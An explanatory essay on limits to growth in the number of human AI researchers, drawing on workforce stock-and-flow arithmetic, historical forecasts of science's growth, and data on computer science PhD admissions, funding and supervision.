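# Can the number of human AI researchers keep growing? Limits on the talent pipeline and what they mean for AI progress

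## Why does it matter whether the number of AI researchers keeps growing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves partly because more and more people work on it. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. This growth has to slow eventually, because training a researcher takes years and only so many people are able and willing to do the work. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the result as a race: either AI systems begin to contribute to AI research before the supply of human researchers runs short, or progress slows.

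An AI researcher is a person whose work improves AI systems or the methods for building them. This includes research engineers, who write and run the code for experiments. Official statistics have no category for AI researchers, so counts differ depending on whether analysts go by occupation, by the skills listed in job adverts, or by whether the job contributes directly to building AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, now uses the last of these definitions. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) applied it in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* and arrived at about 519,000 workers in the United States, compared with nearly 28 million under CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations. The 519,000 still includes data engineers and people who build applications on existing models, so the group that advances the methods is probably much smaller.

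AI progress needs researchers, computing power (compute) and data. Researchers devise new methods and decide which ones to test. They use compute to run experiments that show whether an idea works, and to train the final model. Data is the text, images, code and worked problems that a model learns from. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

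Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply the effect of spending on chips. Effective compute is physical training compute times the efficiency of the algorithms. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. The threefold figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gathers estimates for the first and broadest stage of training, which range from 1.1 times a year to 300 times.

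AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) explains the difference by arguing that research output depends mostly on people. Research organisations in the United States spend about four fifths of the value they produce on pay, and under standard economic assumptions that share measures how strongly output responds to labour. Compute accounts for the remaining fifth, so doubling it with the same workforce raises output by only about 15%. Doubling output once then takes five doublings of compute, or ten years.

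That explanation fits a long history of papers and patents better than it fits a frontier lab. On Douglas and Verstyuk's index, scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. It makes a rough calculation that halving the growth of compute would cut growth in the length of task that AI models can complete by about 45%, even with no matching slowdown in the number of researchers. So researchers may well not be the main input at the frontier. It is unknown whether a lab that is short of researchers could compensate with more chips, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues discuss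 was inconclusive.

### Why steady progress takes ever more people

Suppose improvements to an algorithm get harder to find, so that the first doubling of its efficiency takes 100 people one year, the second takes 200 people one year, and the third takes 400. (These numbers are invented.) A team that stays at 100 people gets its first doubling after one year, its second after three years and its third after seven. To get a doubling every year, the team would have to double in size every year.

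Economists have found this pattern in many fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports that the same economists found research productivity halves every 13 years across the American economy, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly the same.

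One explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. The economist Benjamin Jones offered another, which he called the burden of knowledge: the more a field has discovered, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding anything. Not everyone accepts the finding itself, which depends on a measure of research productivity that Bloom and colleagues devised. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* treats it as still in dispute.

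Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady improvement has needed ever more research effort. There is little evidence that AI research is an exception. Studies of software and AI algorithms find that past advances don't speed up later ones enough for progress to accelerate on its own. Economists call a growth model semi-endogenous if progress continues as long as people keep doing research, but a steady percentage rate of progress needs a growing amount of research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) judges that the trend probably holds for AI research too, but leaves open whether the slowdown has already begun.

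In these models, progress depends on research effort, which can come from AI systems as well as humans. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants could outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. A plateau in the number of human researchers might therefore make little difference if it comes after AI systems can do the research, but could delay progress if it comes a few years earlier.

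### How a research workforce grows

The number of researchers at a given moment is a stock. The people who enter and leave during a year are flows. One rule connects them:

**next year's stock = this year's stock − leavers + entrants**

A workforce that grows by a constant percentage needs more entrants every year. For example, if a workforce of 10,000 researchers grows by 60% a year while 5% of its members leave each year, it needs 6,500 entrants in the first year, 500 to replace those who leave and 6,000 to bring the total to 16,000. By the start of the sixth year the workforce is about 105,000, and the same growth rate requires about 68,000 entrants. Schools, companies and visa offices would then have to supply more than ten times as many people as in the first year.

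Now hold the entrants at 6,500 a year and leave everything else alone.

| Year | Stock at start, growing 60% a year | Entrants this takes | Stock at start, with 6,500 entrants every year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,500 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 2 | 16,000 | 10,400 | 16,000 | 36% |
| 3 | 25,600 | 16,640 | 21,700 | 25% |
| 4 | 40,960 | 26,624 | 27,115 | 19% |
| 5 | 65,536 | 42,598 | 32,259 | 15% |
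| 6 | 104,858 | 68,157 | 37,146 | 12% |

If the number of entrants stays constant, the workforce still grows every year and more than quadruples by the end of the sixth year, but its percentage growth falls from the second year on. The workforce slowly approaches a ceiling of 130,000, where the 5% who leave each year equal the 6,500 who enter. After 20 years it is at about 87,000 and growing by less than 3% a year. Doubling the number of entrants would only double the ceiling. The workforce can keep growing by a given percentage indefinitely only if the number of entrants grows by that percentage too.

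The number of researchers can keep growing even if fewer people enter the field each year, though people often confuse slower growth with no growth or decline. In the first year of the example, the workforce shrinks only if fewer than 500 people enter. With exactly 500 it stays constant, and with anything between 500 and 6,500 it grows, though by less than 60%. If entrants dropped by a third, from 6,500 to about 4,300, the workforce would still grow by 38% that year. 80,000 Hours expects that growth in the research workforce will probably start to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then, but this doesn't imply that the workforce will stop growing or shrink.

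If other inputs stay the same, none of the three cases brings AI progress to a sudden stop. A constant workforce keeps making discoveries, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, as it did for the team of 100. A workforce that grows at a slower but steady rate can sustain steady progress at a lower rate. A shrinking workforce has fewer people to work on harder problems.

### One company, one country, the world

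One employer may be short of researchers even when the field as a whole is not. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a company can grow like that partly by hiring people who already do AI research elsewhere. When a researcher moves between labs in the same country, the national and world totals don't change. A single company's growth is limited mostly by money, reputation and how many newcomers its existing staff can absorb.

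Frontier labs seem to have grown in large part by hiring from the existing pool of AI researchers. While they were doubling or tripling in size each year, the worldwide number of AI publications rose by only 6.3% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Publications are a rough proxy for researchers, and Epoch AI, which collects the lab headcounts, warns that many OpenAI employees work in support roles and that an "AI division" at a larger company may leave out some of those who work on AI. But these measurement problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If labs have grown mainly by drawing on an existing pool, their past growth rates are weak evidence of how fast the pool itself can grow.

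Countries also gain and lose AI researchers through migration. Stanford HAI measures net flow, arrivals minus departures, for AI authors and inventors outside China. On a twelve-month rolling average, the American figure fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, while India had a net outflow of about 17. A researcher who moves from India to the United States changes both national totals but not the world total. Migration can still affect how much research gets done, because someone who moves to a place with more compute and better colleagues may get more done, and someone who can't move may give up research altogether. But a visa rule that leaves one country with a thousand fewer researchers reduces the world total by less than a thousand.

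Governments have reasons to care about how many AI researchers work in their own countries. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which maps the movement of AI workers between countries, describes a European demand for "sovereign AI" that extends to sovereign talent. For the overall pace of AI progress, the world total matters more, or at least the number of researchers anywhere who have enough compute to test their ideas. At that level, poaching and migration mostly cancel out, so the number can grow only if new people learn to do the work or existing researchers stay longer.

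People become AI researchers by several routes. The traditional one is a doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related subject such as statistics. Others join a lab as engineers with a bachelor's or master's degree and learn research on the job, and a few have no relevant degree but are hired for their published code or experiments. Physicists, mathematicians and software developers switch in mid-career, sometimes after a short retraining programme. Countries also gain researchers who trained abroad. The *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, groups the options for the United States similarly: train more students, bring in more graduates from abroad and keep more of those who trained at home, or give capable workers in other sectors a reason to switch. Among the American authors and inventors that Stanford HAI tracks, 42% hold a PhD, 34%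 a master's degree and about 13% a bachelor's. The routes also differ in speed. A good programmer may become useful on a research team within months, whereas a student who starts a doctorate because of this year's salaries will usually need five years or more to finish.

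## Has growth in the number of scientists levelled off before?

Science as a whole grew by a fairly steady percentage each year for almost 300 years. In the 1960s Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, forecast that this steady growth was about to end, and we can now check his forecast against later data.

### Price's forecast

Price set out the evidence in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that science, measured by the number of journals, had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 1700s. The foreword to a later edition of Price's book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, puts science's total growth at about 100,000-fold in three centuries.

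Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, argued that growth is so regular because old science leads to new science. An average paper received about one citation a year, and a new paper cited about 12 others, so there was one new paper a year for every 12 existing papers, which is growth of about 8%. But the arithmetic would be the same if the cause ran the other way, since fast growth in new papers would also produce that many citations. Price also noticed that many people and journals dropped out, so that growth of 7% a year was the difference between perhaps 17% arriving and 10% leaving.

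Price thought this growth had to end because science was outgrowing the society that paid for it. Today in Science History quotes him as saying that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". A review of the book in The New York Review of Books put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the labour force. At the old rate, the five or six more doublings needed to turn every worker into a scientist would take between 55 and 85 years.

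By 1965 Price believed the slowdown had begun. Scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly far below the old trend since about 1950. He estimated that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling is, so he placed the "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern between 1980 and 1995. He expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate in the meantime.

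### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation:

**dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)**

N is the number of scientists, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when N is much smaller than K. The left-hand side is the number of scientists added per year. Dividing both sides by N gives the percentage growth rate, r(1 − N/K), which falls in a straight line from r to zero as N approaches K.

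Suppose r is 7% and the ceiling is a million. At 100,000 scientists the growth rate is still 6.3%, and a good year for funding or a change in who counts as a scientist could easily hide the difference. The number added each year is 6,300 at that point and keeps rising until N reaches half the ceiling, where it peaks at 17,500. Only then does a graph of the total begin to flatten. (Price's three doubling times are roughly what a logistic curve needs to get from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it.)

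The table starts with 10,000 scientists and r at 7%, compounded continuously, and changes only the ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 4 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 39,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| 30 | 76,000 | 80,000 | 82,000 |
| 40 | 142,000 | 158,000 | 164,000 |
| 60 | 402,000 | 573,000 | 667,000 |
| 80 | 732,000 | 1,616,000 | 2,704,000 |
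| 100 | 917,000 | 2,933,000 | 10,966,000 |

After 30 years, a fourfold difference in the ceiling changes the headcount by about 5%. Forecasting is harder in practice because the growth rate, r, is also unknown. Growth of 6.77% a year with no ceiling also leads from 10,000 to 76,000 in 30 years, and it stays within 2% of the first column throughout, too close for anyone to tell the two curves apart using real staff counts. By year 80 it reaches 2.2 million, three times the figure in the first column.

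*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ceiling of an S-shaped curve is generally hard to estimate from early data. Such data reveal a lot about the growth rate and almost nothing about the ceiling, while the reverse is true after the curve's turning point. If the force that limits growth has no effect until halfway up the curve, even perfect early data can't reveal the ceiling. The paper gives forecasts of "peak oil" as an example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising.

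Forecasters can sometimes find a ceiling without inferring it from the growth curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that a disease can't infect more people than exist, so the size of the population sets a limit. For a research workforce, this means using evidence other than past growth rates to work out what would stop growth (a shortage of people, training places or money) and how far away each limit is.

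### Physics after 1970

Growth in American physics doctorates levelled off well before the supply of people ran out. The United States awarded about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970, according to *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994), a talk by a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. If that trend had continued, the number would have reached about 10,000 a year by the mid-1990s. Instead it stayed around 1,000, and *Expansion, and contraction* (2007) gave the same figure.

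Goodstein's explanation begins with the fact that an American professor at a research university produced about 15 doctorates in a typical 30-year career. If the number of professors is constant, only one of the 15 can replace the professor, and the other 14 have to find other work.

Moderate growth in the number of professorships does little to help new doctorates find academic posts. The number of academic researchers in the United States doubled between 1970 and the time of Goodstein's talk. If professorships double every 25 years, there are about three new posts a year for every 100 professors, and two more open up through retirement, which makes about five openings for 50 new doctorates. Employing all of them as professors would require very fast growth, which American universities came closer to achieving in the 1950s and 1960s. Goodstein thought that doubling federal support for basic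 research would relieve the problem for only a few years.

Students noticed the shortage of posts. Goodstein reports that the number of the best American students going to graduate school began to fall around 1970, and that foreign students took their places. Universities also kept more people in temporary postdoctoral jobs. So physics had more would-be researchers than posts, and it was demand for them that stopped growing. This makes physics a better precedent for what happens to a research field when its funding stops growing than for a shortage of talent.

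"Big Crunch" is also too strong a name for what happened. With 1,000 new doctorates every year, the number of physicists could keep rising. Goodstein's own figure for academic researchers shows that American science kept expanding after 1970, at a pace set by funding.

### How the forecast turned out

Price was clearly right that the old trend in journals could not last. Goodstein extended Price's line to 2000 and got a million journals, but the world had only about 40,000 in 1994. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the line counts every journal ever founded, and Price estimated that two out of three had already died. Even so, the remaining third of a million would be about eight times the 1994 figure.

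By contrast, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, found that the number of publications grew 4.1% a year up to 2018, doubling every 17.3 years, using four combined databases, one of which reaches back to the seventeenth century. They tested Price's idea by fitting one logistic curve to the whole history, and rejected it because exponential growth fitted better. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better than a single exponential. Both fitted far worse than a model in which growth is exponential but the rate changes between historical periods.

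This test has limited power to detect a recent slowdown. Bornmann and colleagues count all accumulated publications, and a few years of slow growth hardly change a total built up over centuries. The publication count can also grow without more scientists if each scientist writes more papers.

Direct counts of researchers cover a shorter period. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Charles Jones, who also co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, uses figures for full-time-equivalent research employment up to 2018. The figures come from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The doubling times below are calculated from his growth rates.

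| | Growth per year to 2003 | Growth per year, 2003–2018 | Doubling time at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (from 1981) | 3.4% | 2.1% | 33 years |
| OECD (from 1981) | 4.1% | 2.8% | 25 years |
| OECD plus China and Russia (from 1991) | 3.2% | 3.0% | 23 years |

Price's doubling time of 10 to 15 years corresponds to growth of roughly 5% to 7% a year, which is higher than any of these figures. The "breakdown" happened in the United States more or less on schedule if it meant the end of the old growth rate, but it hadn't happened by 2018 if it meant that the number of scientists would stop rising, since American research employment nearly tripled between 1981 and 2018.

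Price was also partly right about developing countries. Adding China to the count removes most of the slowdown after 2003, although the combined total still grew much more slowly than the historical rate. Jones is unsure how much weight Chinese research should get in these totals, because some of it went into catching up with existing technology and some into new ideas.

### Population times share

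The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. When changes are small, the growth rates roughly add, so if the population grows by 1% a year and the share by 3%, the number of researchers grows by about 4% a year. The share can't rise forever, even though the population could in principle keep growing.

For most of the period since 1950, the number of researchers in advanced countries grew mainly because a rising share of the population worked in research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put this growth at 4.2% a year between 1950 and 2007. Their breakdown implies that about three percentage points came from the rising share and only about one from population growth.

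They then worked out how much of American economic growth depended on such one-off changes. Output per hour grew by about 2% a year. Of that, 0.4 percentage points (about 20%) came from rising education and other improvements in the quality of labour, 1.2 points (58%) from rising research intensity (the share of workers who do research), and 0.4 points (21%) from population growth. Population growth contributes because a larger population has more researchers, and everyone can use the ideas they find. Jones had earlier found much the same split, with 80% of growth coming from education and research intensity together.

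In Jones's 2021 version, research intensity plays a smaller role, contributing 0.7 points out of 2, while education contributes 0.5 and population 0.3. The rest comes from more people having jobs and from a fall in discrimination that let more people do work that suited them. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between research intensity and population depends on an assumed value for how strongly ideas respond to the number of researchers. Official counts may also miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but in all three versions population growth explains only about a fifth of the total or less.

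None of the larger contributions can continue indefinitely. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but more recent generations have not gone beyond that. Once education, the research share and the other contributions level off, the only source of growth left in Jones's model is population growth, which would raise living standards by about 0.3% a year instead of 2%. Even 0.3% may be optimistic, because women in high-income countries had about 1.7 children on average between 2015 and 2020, too few to keep a population constant without immigration.

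### How many people are left to recruit

The share of people who work as researchers may still rise a long way, even though it can't rise for ever. Jones notes that the world had fewer than 10 million full-time-equivalent researchers out of more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India have more than a billion each. Jones can imagine the number of researchers growing threefold, or even sevenfold, as the rest of the world develops.

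At the 3% annual growth rate of 2003 to 2018, a threefold increase would take 37 years and a sevenfold increase 66 years. This fits Fernald and Jones's expectation that China, India and other emerging economies will keep the world total growing rapidly for at least several decades. A country can expand its training quickly. Fernald and Jones report that China produced almost no science and engineering doctorates in 1978 but about 25% more than the United States by 2010. But the 3% already includes China's expansion, so some of the emerging economies' potential for growth has been used.

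Rich countries have also left many capable people out. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016, according to patent data that Jones cites. If as many women as men became inventors, and the number of men stayed the same, the total would rise by about three quarters. That is a large gain, but it equals only about 19 years of growth at 3% a year. Jones also cites evidence that children who meet inventors are more likely to become inventors, and that girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less contact with inventors than other children with the same maths scores.

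The reply to Price and Goodstein is therefore a good one for science as a whole, because a shortage of people is unlikely to stop growth in the next few decades. But growth could still be slow, since schools and universities take a generation to turn a larger pool of children into researchers, and a sevenfold increase spread over a century would mean growth of only 2% a year.

### One field can grow faster than science

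A single field can take people from other fields, so at first neither population growth nor the overall share of people working in research limits it. The 18-fold rise in research effort on computer chips amounts to about 6% a year, while research employment in the OECD grew at 3% or 4%. Price said in a broadcast talk, *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, that new fields grow explosively at first and later settle to the normal rate. Growth can also level off in one field while academic research as a whole keeps expanding, as happened with American physics doctorates after 1970.

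AI research has this advantage too, but very fast growth uses it up quickly. If a field had 100,000 of the world's 10 million researchers and grew by 60% a year while the total grew by 3%, it would need 60,000 more people in the first year. That is 0.6% of the world's researchers, so other fields would barely be affected. In the fifth year it would need about 390,000, more than the whole world adds that year. Soon afterwards it would contain a tenth of all researchers. At 20% a year, reaching a tenth would take about 15 years.

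The real limit could come sooner or later than this. Most biologists and chemists can't move into AI research without retraining, which makes the usable pool smaller than 10 million. But many software engineers who could make the move don't count as researchers, and new graduates can choose AI before specialising in another subject.

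## How many more PhDs can universities train in computer science and machine learning?

Universities have been training more computer scientists for twenty years, but growth has been slow compared with that of frontier labs. American universities awarded 948 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2004 and 2,982 in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*. That is about 6% a year, or a doubling every 12 years. The agency changed its list of fields in 2021, so part of the rise may come from reclassification. The number grew fastest between 2004 and 2009, at 11% a year, after hardly growing in the ten years before 2004.

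How much faster universities could expand PhD training depends on the supply of applicants, stipend money, supervisors and computing power. Each new student then takes five to seven years to become a researcher.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American departments that award doctorates in computing. Of the 226 departments and schools invited, 141 answered, including eight in Canada. Different departments answer each year, so the association measures trends in fixed groups, such as the 63 departments that reported their doctoral figures every year from 2020 to 2025. Comparing a number for a fixed group with one for all respondents would produce a false trend, because the fixed group is smaller.

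| | Fixed group of 63 departments, computer science only | All 2025 respondents, all computing fields |
|---|---|---|
| New doctoral students, autumn 2025 | 1,446 | 3,140 |
| All doctoral students, 2024–25 | 10,056 | 19,052 |
| Doctorates awarded, 2024–25 | 1,351 | 2,198 |

Some departments skipped some questions, so even figures in the same column don't always cover exactly the same departments.

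### From application to degree

Departments received 47,267 applications for 2025, made 5,955 offers and enrolled 3,140 new doctoral students, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. About one in eight applications led to an offer, and about half of the offers led to enrollment.

Most students then take courses and a qualifying exam before they concentrate on a thesis. In 2024–25, about 26 students per department passed the exam and about 20 received doctorates. Since the exam comes years before the degree, this suggests that a larger group is now working toward the doctorate, although fewer departments answered the question about exams.

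People who earned computing PhDs in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from starting graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The second figure is longer because many students take a master's degree first. The median age at graduation was almost 31.

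Computing power probably limits what students can work on more than it limits how many there are. The Computing Research Association's survey report has no figures for hardware, but its figures for research spending give a rough idea. Among American departments with 26 to 50 professors, the median one spent $10.8 million of outside money on research in 2025. If such a department has 38 professors with four students each, that is about $70,000 per student a year, which also has to cover stipends, other staff and overheads and is too little to train a frontier model. But students can earn a doctorate by working on theory, training small models or studying models that a company has released, so a shortage of chips needn't reduce the number of degrees. It may mean that new graduates join labs with little experience of large training runs.

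### Why degrees rose while admissions fell

In the fixed group, departments awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020 and a record 1,351 in 2025, a rise of 51%. The number of new students peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and was almost as high in 2024, but fell 15% to 1,446 in 2025. The Computing Research Association found a similar pattern in a larger sample of departments that answered in both 2024 and 2025. Across all computing fields, the number of new doctoral students fell 12.8% while the number of doctorates awarded rose 14.4%.

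Both can happen at once because the two numbers describe different people. The graduates of 2025 mostly started in 2019 or 2020, and those who started in 2025 won't graduate until about 2031. The table estimates when each autumn's intake in the fixed group will graduate by adding the median of 5.7 years. The figures for 2020 and 2024 are calculated from the percentage changes the association gives.

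| Start of doctorate | New computer science students | When half of those who finish will have their degree |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | about 1,230 | mid-2026 |
| Autumn 2021 | 1,714 | mid-2027 |
| Autumn 2024 | about 1,700 | mid-2030 |
| Autumn 2025 | 1,446 | mid-2031 |

The number of doctorates could keep rising for a year or two. The association attributes the record number of degrees to large intakes between 2020 and 2022, and suggests that 2025 may be at or near the peak. But the 2020 intake was not large, and most of the big 2021 intake is probably still studying, since a student who started in autumn 2021 had been enrolled for less than four years when the 2024–25 academic year ended. Departments also seem to expect an increase. The 86 that gave a forecast for the following year expected about 23 doctorates each, compared with the 20 each that departments reported for 2025, although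 larger departments may have been more likely to answer.

The Computing Research Association expects the fall in admissions to reduce the number of doctorates awarded in the early 2030s, which agrees with the table. The decline will be gradual because some students finish in four years and others in eight. If later intakes stay at the 2025 level and the same share of students finish, the number of doctorates will eventually be about 15% lower than if intakes had stayed at the 2024 level, but still higher than the number the 2020 intake will produce.

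The total number of doctoral students reacts sooner. In autumn 2025, the fixed group took in only about 95 more doctoral students than it had graduated the previous year, so its total will shrink if more than about 1% of its 10,056 students leave without a degree in a year.

Any expansion would face the same delay. If a government decided today to pay for more places, the first extra students could start in autumn 2027, and half of those who finish would have their doctorates by about mid-2033. If 80,000 Hours is right that growth in the research workforce will slow in the early 2030s, the slowdown will probably have started by then. Until about 2031, the number of new doctorates will depend mostly on people who have already enrolled.

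### Who pays for a doctoral place?

Doctoral students in computing seldom pay the full cost of their training. Of the 2024 graduates, 85% had tuition waived or covered. Departments also pay students to teach or do research. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* counts about 18,700 supported students. About 7,700 are teaching assistants, whom universities pay almost entirely from their own funds, so the number of these places depends partly on how many undergraduates and master's students there are to teach. Another 9,600 are research assistants, and outside grants pay for 60% of them. Outside money of all kinds pays for a third of all supported students.

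A small cut in grants can cause a large fall in admissions. Suppose outside funding for research assistants fell by 10%, removing about 570 places, or only 3% of all supported students. Departments are reluctant to drop people who are halfway through a thesis, so nearly all the lost places would come from new admissions. Admissions would then drop by about 18%, more than they did in 2025. They could recover the next year, even without new money, because each graduating class frees its places. This example is invented and doesn't show that a funding cut caused the 2025 drop, but it is a reason not to treat one bad year as the start of a long decline.

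In a fixed group of 57 American departments, the median department's research spending from outside sources rose 16% in 2025, to $10.0 million, before adjusting for inflation. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while in the poorest quarter of departments it hardly changed. Spending also reflects grants that professors won earlier. A professor who takes on a student has to guess whether there will be money for the next five years, which was hard to do in 2025. Higher Ed Dive lists the Trump administration's disruptions to federal research funding among the pressures that led universities to cut their budgets that year.

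Congress then funded research for 2026, including $8.4 billion for the Department of Energy's Office of Science and $47.2 billion for the National Institutes of Health, most of which has little to do with computing (Council of Graduate Schools, 2026). These totals don't show how many grants will go to computing departments, or whether professors now feel safe enough to take on more students. Federal fellowships affect the number of PhD places less than grants do. In the survey, outside sources of every kind paid for only about 410 full fellowships, or 2% of supported students. However, fellows may be among the strongest students, and their median stipend is higher.

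A government could afford to fund twice as many computer science PhD students. The median research assistant in an American computer science department gets about $27,400 for nine months. Paying that to another 19,000 students, enough to double the number at all the departments that responded, would cost about $520 million a year, or about 6% of the budget of the Office of Science. Fees, summer pay and equipment would raise the total considerably, perhaps to more than double. The government would also have to find people to supervise the extra students.

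### How many students can a professor supervise?

The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor (one who has a permanent post or is on the way to one). At that rate, a department with 40 professors produces about 18 doctorates a year. To produce 36, it would need either 80 professors or 0.9 doctorates a year per professor.

The departments that responded to the survey had 4,791 tenure-track professors in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics*, and awarded 2,198 doctorates. At 0.45 doctorates per professor, doubling the number of doctorates would take about 4,900 more professors. Departments filled only 360 tenure-track posts in 2025, and many of the people hired were already professors elsewhere. In the same 89 departments, the number of professors grew by about 2.3% a year between 2020 and 2025, which would double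 it in 30 years. But departments that gave hiring plans expected their tenure-track numbers to grow by about 14% in two years, which would double them in about 11 years if that growth continued.

But 0.45 is an average, and it can change. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 51% while the number of professors rose by only 12%. The two figures come from different fixed groups, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it. Most of the recent growth must have come from more doctorates per professor. Professors now have about four doctoral students each. Some could probably take on six or eight if they had the money, especially with help from postdocs, though each student would get less of the professor's time.

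#### Are departments losing their professors?

The numbers of assistant, associate and full professors fell by 6.6%, 1.1% and 5.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. This was the first time since at least 2020 that all three fell in the same year. The total for the fixed group fell from about 3,480 professors to 3,320, or nearly 5%.

Other figures from the same survey are hard to reconcile with a fall of this size. Departments filled 360 tenure-track posts and reported 267 departures, so the number of professors should have risen even if everyone who left was on the tenure track. The Computing Research Association gave departments formal definitions of each role for the first time in 2025, and some people may have changed category without changing jobs. Some of the new hires may also not have started yet. Higher Ed Dive reports that the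 number of tenure-track staff across all academic fields rose by 7% that year. Computing may have lost professors, but one year of data collected under new definitions is weak evidence of that.

Only 20 of the 267 professors who left took a job outside academia, while 105 retired and 101 moved to another university. Professors who move to another university can usually still supervise, so the departures reduce the number of supervisors much less than the total suggests. Industry draws away more people when they choose their first job. About 61% of the 2025 graduates whose jobs are known went into industry, and 32% stayed in academia.

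Departments also struggle to fill posts. They tried to hire 388 assistant professors and hired 303. The most common reason given for unfilled posts of all kinds was that candidates had turned down the offer (46% of responses), followed by a lack of suitable candidates (21%). Some of the candidates who declined presumably filled posts at other universities instead.

#### Supervisors over a whole career

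A professor who produces 0.45 doctorates a year for 30 years trains 13 or 14 people, close to Goodstein's figure for physics. So although professors are scarce in any given year, over a generation they can train many times the number of people needed to replace them.

How fast the number of professors can grow depends on how many graduates become professors. If s is that share and a career lasts 30 years, then roughly:

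**yearly growth in professors = 0.45 × s − 1/30**

| Share of new doctorates who become professors | Growth in the number of professors | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0% | never |
| 10% | 1.2% a year | 60 years |
| 20% | 5.7% a year | 13 years |
| 30% | 10.2% a year | 7 years |

The share is now close to the bottom of this range. About a third of newly hired assistant professors come from other universities. That leaves roughly 200 new professors a year, or about 9% of the number of doctorates that the respondents award. If a fifth of graduates became professors, the number of professors would double in 13 years. Their students would need about six more years to finish, so the number of doctorates would double in slightly under 20 years. Many graduates also work as postdocs before becoming professors, which adds to the delay.

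Universities could eventually have many more supervisors if they had posts to offer and could persuade enough graduates to take them. Until the early 2030s, the quickest way to admit more students is to fund existing professors to supervise them.

### Are applicants or places scarce?

Applications to departments in the fixed group rose 78%, from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, with most of the increase coming from international students. Admissions therefore seem much more likely to have fallen because departments had too few places they could fund and supervise than because too few people wanted a doctorate.

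The survey counts applications rather than people, so someone who applies to 12 departments counts 12 times. Applicants who are nervous about their chances may now apply to more departments than applicants did in 2022, which could account for much of the rise. For this to account for all of it, the average applicant would have to be sending 78% more applications than three years earlier, for instance 14 instead of 8.

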